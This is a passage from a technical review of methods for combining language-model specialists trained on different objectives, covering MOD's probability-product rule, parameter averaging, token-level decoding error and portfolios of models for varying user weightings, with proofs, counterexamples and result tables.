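Under the KL penalty, C is about 150 times as likely as X, and that ratio can be used to work out how much more helpful C is. Under the chi-squared penalty, the slope of f is −1 at zero and 3 at four, the highest ratio a response can reach here. Moving probability to A therefore raises the penalty by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per unit. A's lead over C is 0.5, so all the probability goes to A, leaving none for C or X. The best penalised value at equal weights is 0.35, but a method that can't tell C from X can guarantee at most 0.20, by giving C half the time and X the other half.

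The general theorem covers every f that is not a barrier function, which means that its slope is defined at zero. Take any method that combines models using only the reference policy, the specialists and the weights. For any required loss T, and any number N ≥ 4 of responses, there are rewards for which every specialist is exactly optimal but the combination is worse than some other policy by at least T. This is true of both the average weighted reward and the penalised value. The proof builds such rewards:

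1. Start from a uniform reference policy with β = 1. Because the slope of f is finite at zero, the penalty's resistance has a maximum.
2. Give each of two specialists a favourite response whose reward is ahead of all the others by more than this maximum. Each specialist then always gives its favourite.
3. Make each specialist's favourite so bad on the other objective that neither favourite does well at equal weights.
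4. Hide a good compromise among the other N − 2 responses. The specialists never produce it, so the method's output can't depend on where it is. Put it where the method gives the lowest probability, which is at most 1/(N − 2).

The last line of the printed proof mistakenly treats the combination as a policy that always gives one response, so that its penalty equals the penalty for always giving the compromise and the two cancel. A real method may spread its probability over several responses, which lowers its penalty. Making the rewards larger repairs the proof. With a uniform reference policy, the penalties of any two policies differ by at most r, the range of f between 0 and N. Shi and colleagues include a margin of T(N − 2)/(N − 3) in the compromise's lead, and replacing T with T + r there covers the difference.

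The loss can be arbitrarily large only because the rewards can be. But the scale of the rewards doesn't affect what share of the possible gain in average reward a method misses. In the construction, that share is at least (N − 3)/(N − 2), where N is the number of responses. With 1,002 responses, it is at least 99.9%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that developers who want to combine models should avoid the chi-squared and total variation penalties. Total variation has f(x) = |x − 1|/2, whose slope is either −½ or ½. At β = 0.1, a lead in reward of just over 0.1 is enough to make a specialist give the same response every time.

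Still, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chi-squared penalty protects better than KL against exploiting errors in a learned reward. The paper avoids zero probabilities by adding a KL term with weight γ, and its statistical guarantee is the same for any γ above 0 and up to 1. A small γ is more of a problem when combining models. In the four-response example, γ = 0.01 would give C a probability below 10⁻⁴³ under the helpfulness specialist. In theory, this preserves the information about C, but no training run could fit a number that small.

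The barrier condition matters even with one objective. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) ask when a developer can replace the reward with a function of the policy, as DPO does. For a smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, this works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. Convexity isn't needed for this, but it helps when combining models, because the combination has to invert the slope. The f they propose, ½(log x)², has slope (log x)/x, which rises and then falls, so a slope of 0.2 could mean that the specialist made a response either 1.3 or 12.7 times as likely as before.

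Training without any penalty is fairly common. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for long chains of reasoning, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that such a model will move far from its starting point anyway. A model trained this way for a limited time still has positive probabilities, but the theory no longer connects them to a reward.

### Specialists that are only nearly optimal

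With a KL penalty the record exists, but it consists largely of small probabilities, and errors in those barely affect the training objective. Suppose both specialists in the original three-response example give C one time in a million instead of one time in 150. Each is still within 0.0007 of the best achievable value on its own objective, so a developer who tested it would find nothing wrong. But their equal-weight product gives C 1% of the time instead of 98.7%. Its penalised value is −0.03, compared with 0.39 for the optimum and 0.17 for the untrained reference policy.

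A guarantee for the combination therefore has to limit errors in the probabilities, and good performance by each specialist is not enough. Shi and colleagues prove one for the KL penalty. Let p_i be the ideal specialist for objective i and π_i the actual one. The bound uses two constants:

- L is the largest error in log-probability, |log p_i(y|x) − log π_i(y|x)|, over all specialists, prompts and responses.
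- c is an upper limit on KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i), the divergence of the reference policy from the actual and ideal specialists.

(The paper writes C for the second constant, which here is the name of a response.) The value gap of the product, divided by β, is then at most

$$2\,e^{c}\,L.$$

With c = 1 and L = 0.1 this is about 0.54, or 0.054 in units of reward at β = 0.1.

Shi and colleagues describe c as a small constant, since the penalty and early stopping keep specialists near the reference policy. But the penalty limits KL(π_i‖π_ref), whereas c limits the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_i), which is large whenever a specialist almost never produces a response that the reference policy often produces. For the helpfulness specialist at β = 0.1, KL(π_i‖π_ref) is 1.06 and KL(π_ref‖π_i) is 7.24. The factor e^c is then about 1,400, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

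Fortunately, the bound doesn't need c. The product of the actual specialists is the exact optimum for a slightly wrong reward, which differs from the right one by β Σ w_i log(p_i/π_i) plus a constant. This difference lies between −βL and βL, so its range s is at most 2βL. The earlier bounds for training on the wrong reward, s and s²/(8β), then give

$$\frac{\text{value gap}}{\beta}\;\le\;\min\!\Big(2L,\ \frac{L^2}{2}\Big).$$

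At L = 0.1, this is 0.005, less than a hundredth of the printed figure. Small errors are therefore much less harmful than the theorem suggests.

L may never be small, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so errors add up. If the errors all have the same sign, L = 0.1 over 500 tokens allows an average error of only 0.0002 per token. An average error of 0.01 would make L equal to 5, and the sharper bound would then allow a loss of 10β. L is also a maximum over all possible responses, including gibberish that no training example resembles. Errors on most of these responses don't affect the result, because the product hardly ever gives them, but errors on the compromise responses do.

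DPO can leave such responses badly fitted. Pipano and colleagues prove that its loss is the same whether the penalty covers every response or only those in the dataset, so minimizing it can produce a policy that moves probability to responses nobody compared. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside, the optimum under the dataset-only penalty gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. If the ideal specialist would have left one of those responses at its reference probability, L is then at least 1. This drop in probability is consistent with *probability displacement*, a known effect of DPO training in which both the preferred and the rejected responses become less likely.

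Still, real specialists seem to contain some information about responses they rarely give. Shi and colleagues tried negative weights on a safety dataset, which the formula allows as long as the weights add up to one. As they moved the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the average harmlessness score fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88, so the negatively weighted harmlessness specialist was steering the combined model toward harmful answers. The results don't quite match an optimum, because the model made for weights (4, −3) scores 98.5 on the (5, −4) weighted sum, slightly above the 97.0 of the model made for (5, −4). With only 200 test prompts, that difference could be noise.

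### Specialists trained towards a different optimum

Some training algorithms have a different target from the penalised optimum, so running them for longer doesn't fix the mismatch. One example is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out which policies GRPO training leaves unchanged, ignoring the algorithm's clipping of large updates.

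They find that GRPO departs from the usual formula in two ways. Its penalty acts in training like the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Because of the penalty, a specialist's probabilities are not the reference probabilities times an exponential of the reward, so multiplying GRPO specialists together doesn't give the optimum for the weighted sum. A developer could combine the models with the forward KL formula instead, but the division by the standard deviation would remain. With large groups, the formula recovers r_i/σ_i as the reward for objective i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of rewards under that specialist. If one specialist's standard deviation is half another's, its objective gets twice the intended weight relative to the other.

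With groups of two, the sizes of the rewards have no effect, because each response gets +1 for winning or −1 for losing. In the running example, C could score 0.5 on both objectives or −0.5 on both. Either way, the ranking would be A, C, B for helpfulness and B, C, A for harmlessness, so training would have the same target. But at equal weights C is the best response in the first case and the worst in the second, and no method could tell from the specialists which case it was.

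Vojnovic and Yun show that combining the ordinary KL penalty with subtracting the average, without dividing by the standard deviation, restores the usual form.

### Choosing one token at a time

Now suppose the specialists are perfect. Two of them write two-token texts, and each starts with a half the time and b the other half. After a, both continue the same way. After b, one writes c 99% of the time and d 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse.

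At equal weights, the products for texts that start with *a* add up to 0.5, while those for texts that start with *b* add up to only 0.5 × 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0995. The exact product therefore starts with *a* about 83% of the time. The token rule compares only the two models' probabilities for the first token, which are identical, so it starts with *a* 50% of the time. The models' disagreement appears only after *b* has been chosen.

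Picking the likeliest token, as MOD did in its experiments, can do worse than sampling. If both models gave b 51% and a had only one continuation, this rule would always start with b. Both texts it could then produce would be about ten times less likely under the product than the text starting with a.

The size of the error has an exact formula. Let ρ_t be the sum of the products over all possible next tokens at step t, before rescaling, which falls as the models disagree more. Let S_w be the same sum over complete texts. For a text sampled from the token rule, the value gap is

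$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{1}{\rho_t}\Big]-\log\frac{1}{S_w}\Big).$$

In the example, the error is about 0.30β. It would be zero if every text led to the same total disagreement, so the error arises because some openings lead to more disagreement than others.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a simpler case of the same problem, with one model and a rule about its output. The model writes three random binary digits, and exactly one of them must be a 1. The three valid strings should each appear a third of the time. If the model only rules out impossible digits at each step, 100 appears half the time and 010 and 001 a quarter each, because it picks the first digit without accounting for how many valid strings start with that digit.

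Researchers encountered this problem in robotics before it arose in language models. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) averaged the value estimates of two separately trained policies and bounded the resulting error by how much the policies diverge. It predicted that more random policies would combine better. For language models, that favours a stronger penalty, which keeps the specialists closer together. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) then derived the missing term exactly, as a running total of the future divergence between the policies. For text, this means multiplying each candidate token's score by the sum of the products over every possible continuation. In the example, the factor is 1 for a and 0.199 for b, which gives the correct 83%.

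*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the simple average is exact for a single step and that its error grows with the number of steps. If a text consisted of 100 independent choices like the one between a and b, the value gap would be 30β, or 3.0 at β = 0.1, which is more than the full range of either reward in the running example. The gap may be smaller for real texts, since specialists that started from the same model agree on most tokens.

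Nobody can compute the exact correction for long texts, because it sums over every continuation. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) recommends importance sampling, which generates texts with the token rule and reweights them afterwards. Chan and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the token rule. The 100 choices would require tens of billions of samples. Their sequential Monte Carlo method corrects during generation, so it can drop a bad opening as soon as the disagreement appears. It will help less if the disagreement comes hundreds of tokens later, because the method may already have dropped the partial texts with better openings.

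It is less clear how much the correction improves the answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplied the answer probabilities that one model gave after several chains of reasoning, and tried the same kind of correction. The correction mostly changed the wording of answers and had little effect on task performance. But those were copies of a single model working on the same question, and specialists for opposed objectives probably disagree more, and about more than wording.

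A third option is to score a partial text by the average reward it would get if the reference policy finished it, as *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* does. That requires reward models, which MOD was designed to avoid. The average reward is also not quite the right quantity, because the exact optimum depends on the average of exp(R_w/β). If one completion in ten has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the average reward is 0.1. At β = 0.1, β times the logarithm of the average exponential is 0.77, because the optimal policy would favor the good completion.

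### Different penalties and starting points

The product rule also assumes that every specialist had the same penalty strength. If the strengths differ and the developer ignores this, the product is still an exact optimum, but for the wrong weighting. Objective i gets a weight proportional to w_i/β_i, so the more lightly penalised specialist counts for more. Suppose the helpfulness specialist had β = 0.1 and the harmlessness specialist had β = 0.3. Equal weights then act like weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the point in the running example where A ties with C. The product gives C only half the time, compared with 98.7% if both specialists had been trained at 0.1.

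The general formula corrects for this with exponents of w_iβ_i/β, but the developer must know each β_i, and someone who downloads finished models may not. Early stopping makes the correction less accurate, because a model that stops training early has moved less than its nominal β implies, and the proportional shortfall may vary between responses.

Specialists with different reference policies cause a similar shift. If specialist i started from ρ_i, and all had the same β, the product is

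$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_i\rho_i(y)^{w_i}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_w(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the optimum for the right weighted sum, but with a penalty for moving away from the product of the starting models, so a response that one starting model rarely gave starts at a disadvantage. If the harmlessness specialist had started from a model that gave C one time in a thousand and split the rest between A and B, the equal-weight product at β = 0.1 would give C 77% of the time. Dividing each specialist's probabilities by those of its own starting model, then multiplying the result by a chosen reference policy, removes the problem but requires running the starting models for every token.

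Shi and colleagues also apply MOD to models that developers fine-tuned on example answers, without a reward. They assume that such fine-tuning implicitly optimises some reward under a KL penalty. This is true of almost any model, since π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). The combined model is then optimal for a weighted sum of these implicit rewards, but they may not measure what the developer wanted, such as coding ability or safety. Their scale is also arbitrary, so a weight of 0.75 on the coding model has no fixed meaning, and the developer has to find good weights by testing. The good results with a coding model and two general ones are therefore evidence that the method works in practice rather than evidence for the theorem.

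### Prompts and responses outside the training data

All of this theory assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately, an assumption that Shi and colleagues list among their limitations. Training can't do this for a real network, and in use the network also receives prompts that were not in its training data. A specialist that is close to ideal on its training prompts may therefore have a large L on other prompts.

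This problem is more serious for combined models than for a single model. A specialist used alone mostly gives responses like those it gave in training. The product is most valuable when it finds a compromise that neither specialist would normally give, but the specialists had the least training on such responses. For a long text, a good compromise may be so unlikely under both specialists that neither produced anything like it during training. Its probability under the product then depends on how the two networks happen to generalise.

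## Does averaging the models' parameters work as well?

MOD has to run every specialist for every token. *Parameter averaging* is cheaper, because the developer merges the specialists into one network and then runs only that network. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed it for models trained on different rewards. If specialist i has parameters θ_i, the merged model has

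$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,$$

where the *mixing coefficients* λ_i are non-negative and add up to one. The developer can set them equal to the weights w, or try several values on held-out prompts and keep the best.

Like MOD, parameter averaging requires one training run per objective, but generating text takes no more time or memory than with a single model, and a new weighting requires only a new average. However, the specialists must have the same architecture and starting model.

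In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) personalised a 7-billion-parameter model by averaging specialists' parameters. They trained six specialists, two with opposite preferences for each of three features: the reader's expertise, the amount of detail and the tone. Averaging one specialist per feature gives eight combinations. Adding a sassy and a sarcastic tone doubled this to sixteen with only two more training runs. They compared the averaged models with a single model trained on all the combinations, with the preferences written in the prompt. With eight combinations, and excluding ties, the averaged models won 53% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged but only 44% when people did. No combination included both sides of an opposed pair, so this is weak evidence about specialists whose objectives conflict directly.

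### Why an average might be optimal

Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model does at least as well on every reward as picking a specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities λ. The second is that the averages include a model for every Pareto-optimal trade-off, so some average is optimal for any weighting. They define "optimal" relative to the models that the same training procedure can produce. Shi and colleagues examine a stricter version, in which the best parameters for any weighting are an average of the specialists' parameters.

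One reason to expect similar results from averaging the parameters is that fine-tuning usually moves a large model's parameters only a little. Over small distances, the network's next-token scores, called logits, are nearly linear in the parameters, so averaging the parameters nearly averages the logits. Since probabilities are rescaled exponentials of logits, averaging the logits amounts to multiplying the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power λ_i, which is MOD's rule. Rame and colleagues prove a general version of this approximation, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods are identical if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer.

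The other argument treats each reward as a quadratic function of the parameters,

$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2,$$

where η_i is how steeply the reward falls away from its specialist. The optimum for a weighting w is then an average, but its mixing coefficients are proportional to w_iη_i instead of w_i. If helpfulness falls three times as steeply as harmlessness, equal weights call for coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25.

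In a real network the steepness also varies from one parameter to another, so no single coefficient suits them all. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness on any parameter, and suppose each specialist's parameters score Δ below the other's on the other's reward. At equal weights, the bound simplifies to

$$\frac{\Delta}{4}\Big(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\Big)^2.$$

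This is 3% of Δ when M is 2, 17% when M is 10, and never more than 25%. These figures apply when the developer finds the best mixing coefficients.

An example by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows how much that assumption matters. A model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the optimum for equal weights is at (2, −0.6). An equal average gives (2, 0), which loses 0.9. The best average, with a coefficient of 0.71 on the second specialist, loses 0.26. Most of the loss therefore comes from using the weights as mixing coefficients, and the rest occurs because the optimum isn't on the line between the specialists.

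Rame and colleagues also tested averaging on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with rewards for the completeness and factual accuracy of summaries. They compared the front from averaging with the front from retraining models for many weightings, measuring the area that each failed to cover. On news articles, averaging left 0.367 uncovered and retraining left 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging left 1.176 and retraining left 1.186. Averaging still worked when training on the news task was twice as long. In most of the other language tests, however, both reward models judged the general quality of an answer, so the rewards conflicted little. In image captioning, the front improved when the average also included a model trained on the equal-weight sum of the rewards, so averaging the specialists alone had missed some of the best trade-offs.

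### A network in which no average is optimal

Shi and colleagues disprove the strict hypothesis with a two-layer network and three responses. Objective i gives response i a reward of 1 and the others 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1, so the ideal specialist for objective i has a logit of 1 for response i and 0 for the others.

1. The network multiplies a fixed input of 1 by three numbers, one for each hidden unit, and then by a matrix that turns the hidden units into three logits.
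2. In specialist i, only hidden unit i is active, with a value of 1, and its only connection leads to response i, also with a value of 1. The logit is 1 × 1 = 1, as required.
3. In the averaged model, hidden unit i has the value λ_i and so does its connection. The logit of response i is therefore λ_i².
4. For the weights (0, 1/3, 2/3), the optimal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any constant because only differences between logits matter. Since squares can't be negative, t is at least 0.
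5. The mixing coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits, which add up to at least 0 + 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.39. But mixing coefficients add up to 1, so no average is optimal.

The loss is small, though. With mixing coefficients equal to the weights, the averaged model gives the three responses probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, compared with the optimal 23%, 32% and 45%. Its value gap is about 0.005, compared with 0.037 for the reference policy, so averaging achieves 87% of the possible improvement. The best coefficients, roughly (0, 0.3, 0.7), reduce the gap only to 0.004. The example shows that averaging is not always optimal, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss.

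Squaring mostly weakens the effect of training. If two specialists use separate hidden units in this way, the logits of their equal average are half what they should be, as if the developer had doubled β. In the running example with β = 0.1, that would lower the probability of the compromise, C, from 98.7% to 86%, and the penalised value by about 0.02. With K equally weighted objectives, the effect is the same as multiplying β by K.

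The result also depends on where training stores each skill. If the same three specialists all used the first hidden unit and differed only in its connections to the responses, their average would have logits of exactly λ_i and be optimal for every weighting. Similarly, with low-rank adapters, which change a layer by the product of two small matrices, the result depends on which matrices are averaged. Averaging each small matrix separately squares the coefficients and adds cross terms, while averaging the products avoids both.

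Shi and colleagues prove that, for most penalties other than KL, averaging the models' parameters can fail even in a one-layer network. In such a network, averaging the parameters is exactly equivalent to multiplying the specialists' probabilities, but those penalties require a different formula for combining the probabilities.

### Reversing two matrices

Shi and colleagues also make an argument about attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer uses one matrix to compute a query for each token and another to compute a key, then scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves every score unchanged, so the model behaves the same.

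If two specialists have nearly the same matrices and someone flips the sign of both matrices in one of them, averaging the two models equally gives matrices close to zero. The scores are then close to zero too, so the layer draws almost equally on every token. MOD uses only the models' outputs, so the flip doesn't affect it.

Shi and colleagues compared parameter averaging with MOD on T5-large, an older language model, after training one copy for relevance and another for factual accuracy. The two methods performed about equally well. After the researchers reversed the matrices in the last two layers of one copy, averaging did clearly worse than MOD.

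Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to reverse a matrix, because the parameters would have to move far from their starting point, so the test doesn't show that averaging fails in normal use. But the specialists' behaviour alone can't guarantee that averaging will work, since two models that behave identically can produce very different averages.

### Averaging compared with MOD

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 test prompts for an assistant with three objectives, using specialists built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table shows the weighted sum of average rewards. The last column shows the highest sum that any single specialist achieved under the same weights.

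| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | MOD | Averaging | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
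| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The paper's headline 12.8% improvement over averaging comes from the row with equal weights, where MOD scores 0.44 and averaging scores 0.39. The percentage means little because the zero point of each reward is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the models unchanged but cut the improvement to 3.6%.

MOD scores higher at seven of the ten weightings. Averaging scores higher at the other three, which all put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. At every weighting, the averaged model is more helpful than MOD but less harmless and less funny. The two methods therefore make different trade-offs with the same weights, and part of the difference in scores probably comes from poorly chosen coefficients. For a user with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, setting either method's coefficients to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1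 would raise the score, to 0.78 with MOD and 0.81 with averaging.

More surprisingly, one of the specialists beats both methods in every row. At equal weights, the humour specialist alone scores 0.66. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the scores don't include the penalty, and the combined models may have stayed closer to the reference policy.

The averaged model also violates the first hypothesis of Rame and colleagues. The three specialists' scores average 0.31 for harmlessness and 0.60 for humour, while the model made by averaging their parameters equally scores 0.22 and 0.46.

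Later comparisons found almost no difference between parameter averaging and MOD. Xie and colleagues measured the area covered by each method's front, where a larger area is better. Averaging covered 1.06 and MOD 1.08 for helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.12 and 1.09 for helpfulness and humour, and 0.61 and 0.62 for two qualities of summaries.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) reports weighted rewards on a normalised scale. When all the weight is on one objective, averaging and MOD both reduce to the same specialist, yet their scores still differ by up to 0.004, which indicates the level of noise. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on a safety task, averaging scored 0.870 and MOD 0.871. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on two objectives of an assistant task, averaging scored 0.758 and MOD 0.755. MOD led more clearly on one weighting of a summary task, with 0.682 against 0.668.

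### How far apart the specialists can be

Averaging is safest when the specialists' parameters are close together. If a reward's curvature is at most L along the line between two specialists a distance d apart, the reward at the midpoint is at most Ld²/8 below the average of the two specialists' rewards. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound based on the same distance to explain why models fine-tuned from one pretrained model merge better than models trained independently. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that the very large number of parameters in modern language models may also help, but doesn't guarantee a safe merge.

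Starting from the same parameters is not enough for averaging to work if training then moves them far. Adikari and colleagues trained two policies for a simulated running robot from identical initial parameters, but without a pretrained model to stay close to. One judge weighted the two objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other did the reverse. Although these weightings were fairly similar, averaging the two policies didn't produce an adequate compromise. By contrast, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained motion-generation model once for adversarial scenarios and once for realistic ones, and averages of the two resulting models scored above the straight line between the two models' own scores.

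Conflicting objectives can also make the specialists' parameters diverge. Rame and colleagues found that averaging compared best with retraining when the rewards were similar. It did worse than retraining on one pair of conflicting captioning metrics, and its results also got worse when they added an image reward that was inversely related to quality. They accept that averaging will probably do less well when rewards are fully opposed, which is when a good compromise matters most.

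Negative weights take the parameters outside the region between the specialists. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the averaged model repeated a single word, although MOD could still handle those weights.

Xie and colleagues bring the models closer by training each on a mixture of the rewards. In their two-parameter example, one model learns from 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the other from 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂. An equal average loses only 0.0006, compared with 0.9 before. But a user who cares only about r₁ now needs mixing coefficients of 3 and −2 and loses 0.87, whereas they would lose nothing with the original r₁ specialist.

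On the three language tasks, this method covered areas of 1.24, 1.24 and 1.12, well above both ordinary averaging and MOD. However, it moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from the reference model than averaging alone would. The extra distance could make up for the weakening that averaging causes, but it also increases divergence from the reference policy, which the area doesn't measure.

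## How many models does it take to cover every weighting?

A developer who doesn't trust combined models can train ordinary models for a few weightings and give each user the model whose weighting is closest to their own. A finite number of models can keep every user's loss below any chosen limit, even though there are infinitely many weightings.

### A simple covering argument

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and B. By the earlier bound for a changed weighting, a model that is optimal for w has a value gap of at most s for a user with weighting w′, where s is the range of R_w′ − R_w over responses. Since both sets of weights add up to one, some weights rise and others fall by the same total, which is half the summed absolute difference. The weighted sum of a response can rise by at most B times that total, and fall by at most as much, so

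$$\text{value gap}\;\le\;B\sum_i |w'_i-w_i|.$$

Suppose there are two objectives and eleven models, trained with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 on the first objective. Every user's first weight is within 0.05 of some model's, and the second weight differs by the same amount. The two differences add up to at most 0.1, so no user loses more than 0.1B.

The number of models grows quickly with the number of objectives. Suppose we round each weighting to multiples of 1/k that still add up to one. With m objectives, rounding changes the weights by at most m/(2k) in total, so k = 5m keeps the loss within 0.1B. Covering every weighting then takes one model for each way to split k units among the m objectives.

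| Objectives | Spacing of the weights | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/10 | 11 |
| 3 | 1/15 | 136 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 1/25 | 23,751 |

These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer models are often enough. In the running example, the rewards span a range of 2, so the covering argument guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 with eleven models. At β = 0.1, the largest actual loss is about 0.01. Three models, trained for helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and equal weights, keep the loss to about 0.07, compared with a guarantee of 1. Three models do this well because only three responses are worth giving here, whereas the covering argument counts distinct weightings. The loss is largest for users for whom C ties with A or B. Their optimal policy mixes the two tied responses, and a model that nearly always gives one of them loses only a little of the value that comes from staying close to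 the reference policy.

### Portfolios of models

Kim and colleagues look for such small sets systematically. They call a set of policies an (ε, δ)-approximate *portfolio* if, for every weighting w, at least one policy π in the set satisfies

$$J_w(\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,V_w-\delta,$$

where V_w is the best achievable penalised value. A user may lose a share ε of that value plus a fixed amount δ. The share only makes sense if V_w isn't negative.

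Their algorithm, PALM, has three stages:

1. Lay out a grid of weightings. An even grid with a spacing of 0.1 might match a user at (0.95, 0.05) to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. PALM therefore spaces weights by ratio, down to a small cutoff α.
2. Train models only where necessary. For each grid weighting, compare the best value that any existing model achieves with an upper limit on V_w. If they are close, no new model is needed. Otherwise, train one where the difference is largest.
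3. Discard models that the others make redundant.

The second stage needs a limit on V_w for weightings nobody has trained for, and one comes from geometry. For a fixed policy, J_w changes linearly with the weights. V_w is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and between two weightings it can't rise above the straight line joining their best values. In the running example at β = 0.1, the best value is 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.39 for equal weights. Halfway between them it is at most 0.64. The helpfulness model achieves 0.39 there, so its loss is at most 0.25, and the developer knows this without training another model. (The true loss is 0.07.)

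For d objectives and a tolerance μ, Kim and colleagues prove that PALM's portfolio satisfies

$$\varepsilon\le 2\mu,\qquad \delta\le 3d\alpha R_{\max}+2\mu f_{\max},\qquad \text{size}\le d\Big(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac1\alpha\Big)^{d-1}.$$

Here R_max is the largest possible total of the average rewards, ignoring their signs, and f_max is the largest possible penalty. With two objectives, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the theorem's bounds are 556 models and a loss of 20% plus δ, which looks worse than eleven models and a loss of 0.1B. But the theorem is more useful for users whose best achievable value is small, since a fixed loss of 0.1B could eliminate all of that value. A smaller α protects these users, and the number of models grows only with a power of log(1/α).

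The guarantee has several limitations. With a KL penalty, f_max can be enormous, because some policies always give a text that the reference policy almost never produces. The simple covering argument avoids this problem because the penalty is the same for both weightings and cancels. The proof also needs non-negative average rewards, a condition that Kim and colleagues don't list. Without it, two large rewards of opposite sign can nearly cancel, and a 10% change in the weights can then change their sum by far more than 10%. Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the optimum for each weighting, and any shortfall adds to the loss.

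The experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table compares PALM's largest portfolios with the same number of models at evenly spaced weights. The loss is the largest percentage shortfall over a sample of test weightings.

| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Models built | Models kept | Worst loss, PALM | Worst loss, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
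| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

In the safety and assistant tasks, a "model" is a setting of the weights in multi-objective decoding, so building one required no training. For the other two tasks, PALM trained more models than it kept, while an evenly spaced set required training only the models in it. PALM therefore saves storage and testing compared with a larger set, but not training compared with an evenly spaced set of the same size. Its special grid may not matter much, because on the safety task an even grid with the same search and pruning did equally well with three or four models.

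The results also don't test the theorem directly. Kim and colleagues tuned the tolerances without enforcing all of the theorem's conditions, and the scores in three of the four tasks left out the KL penalty.

### Even weights and uneven trade-offs

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the question is whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With equal weights, the answer was that it isn't, almost the same answer as with all the weight on one objective. With weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, the answer was that people generally consider it wrong. Two of three models with evenly spaced weights would therefore have given nearly the same answer. Lee and colleagues credit Das and Dennis with the general observation that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced trade-offs.

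Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, work out how fast the trade-off moves as the weight changes. For one prompt, two objectives and a KL penalty, with weight a on the first objective, the speed along the front is

$$v(a)=\frac{\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_a}(r_1-r_2),$$

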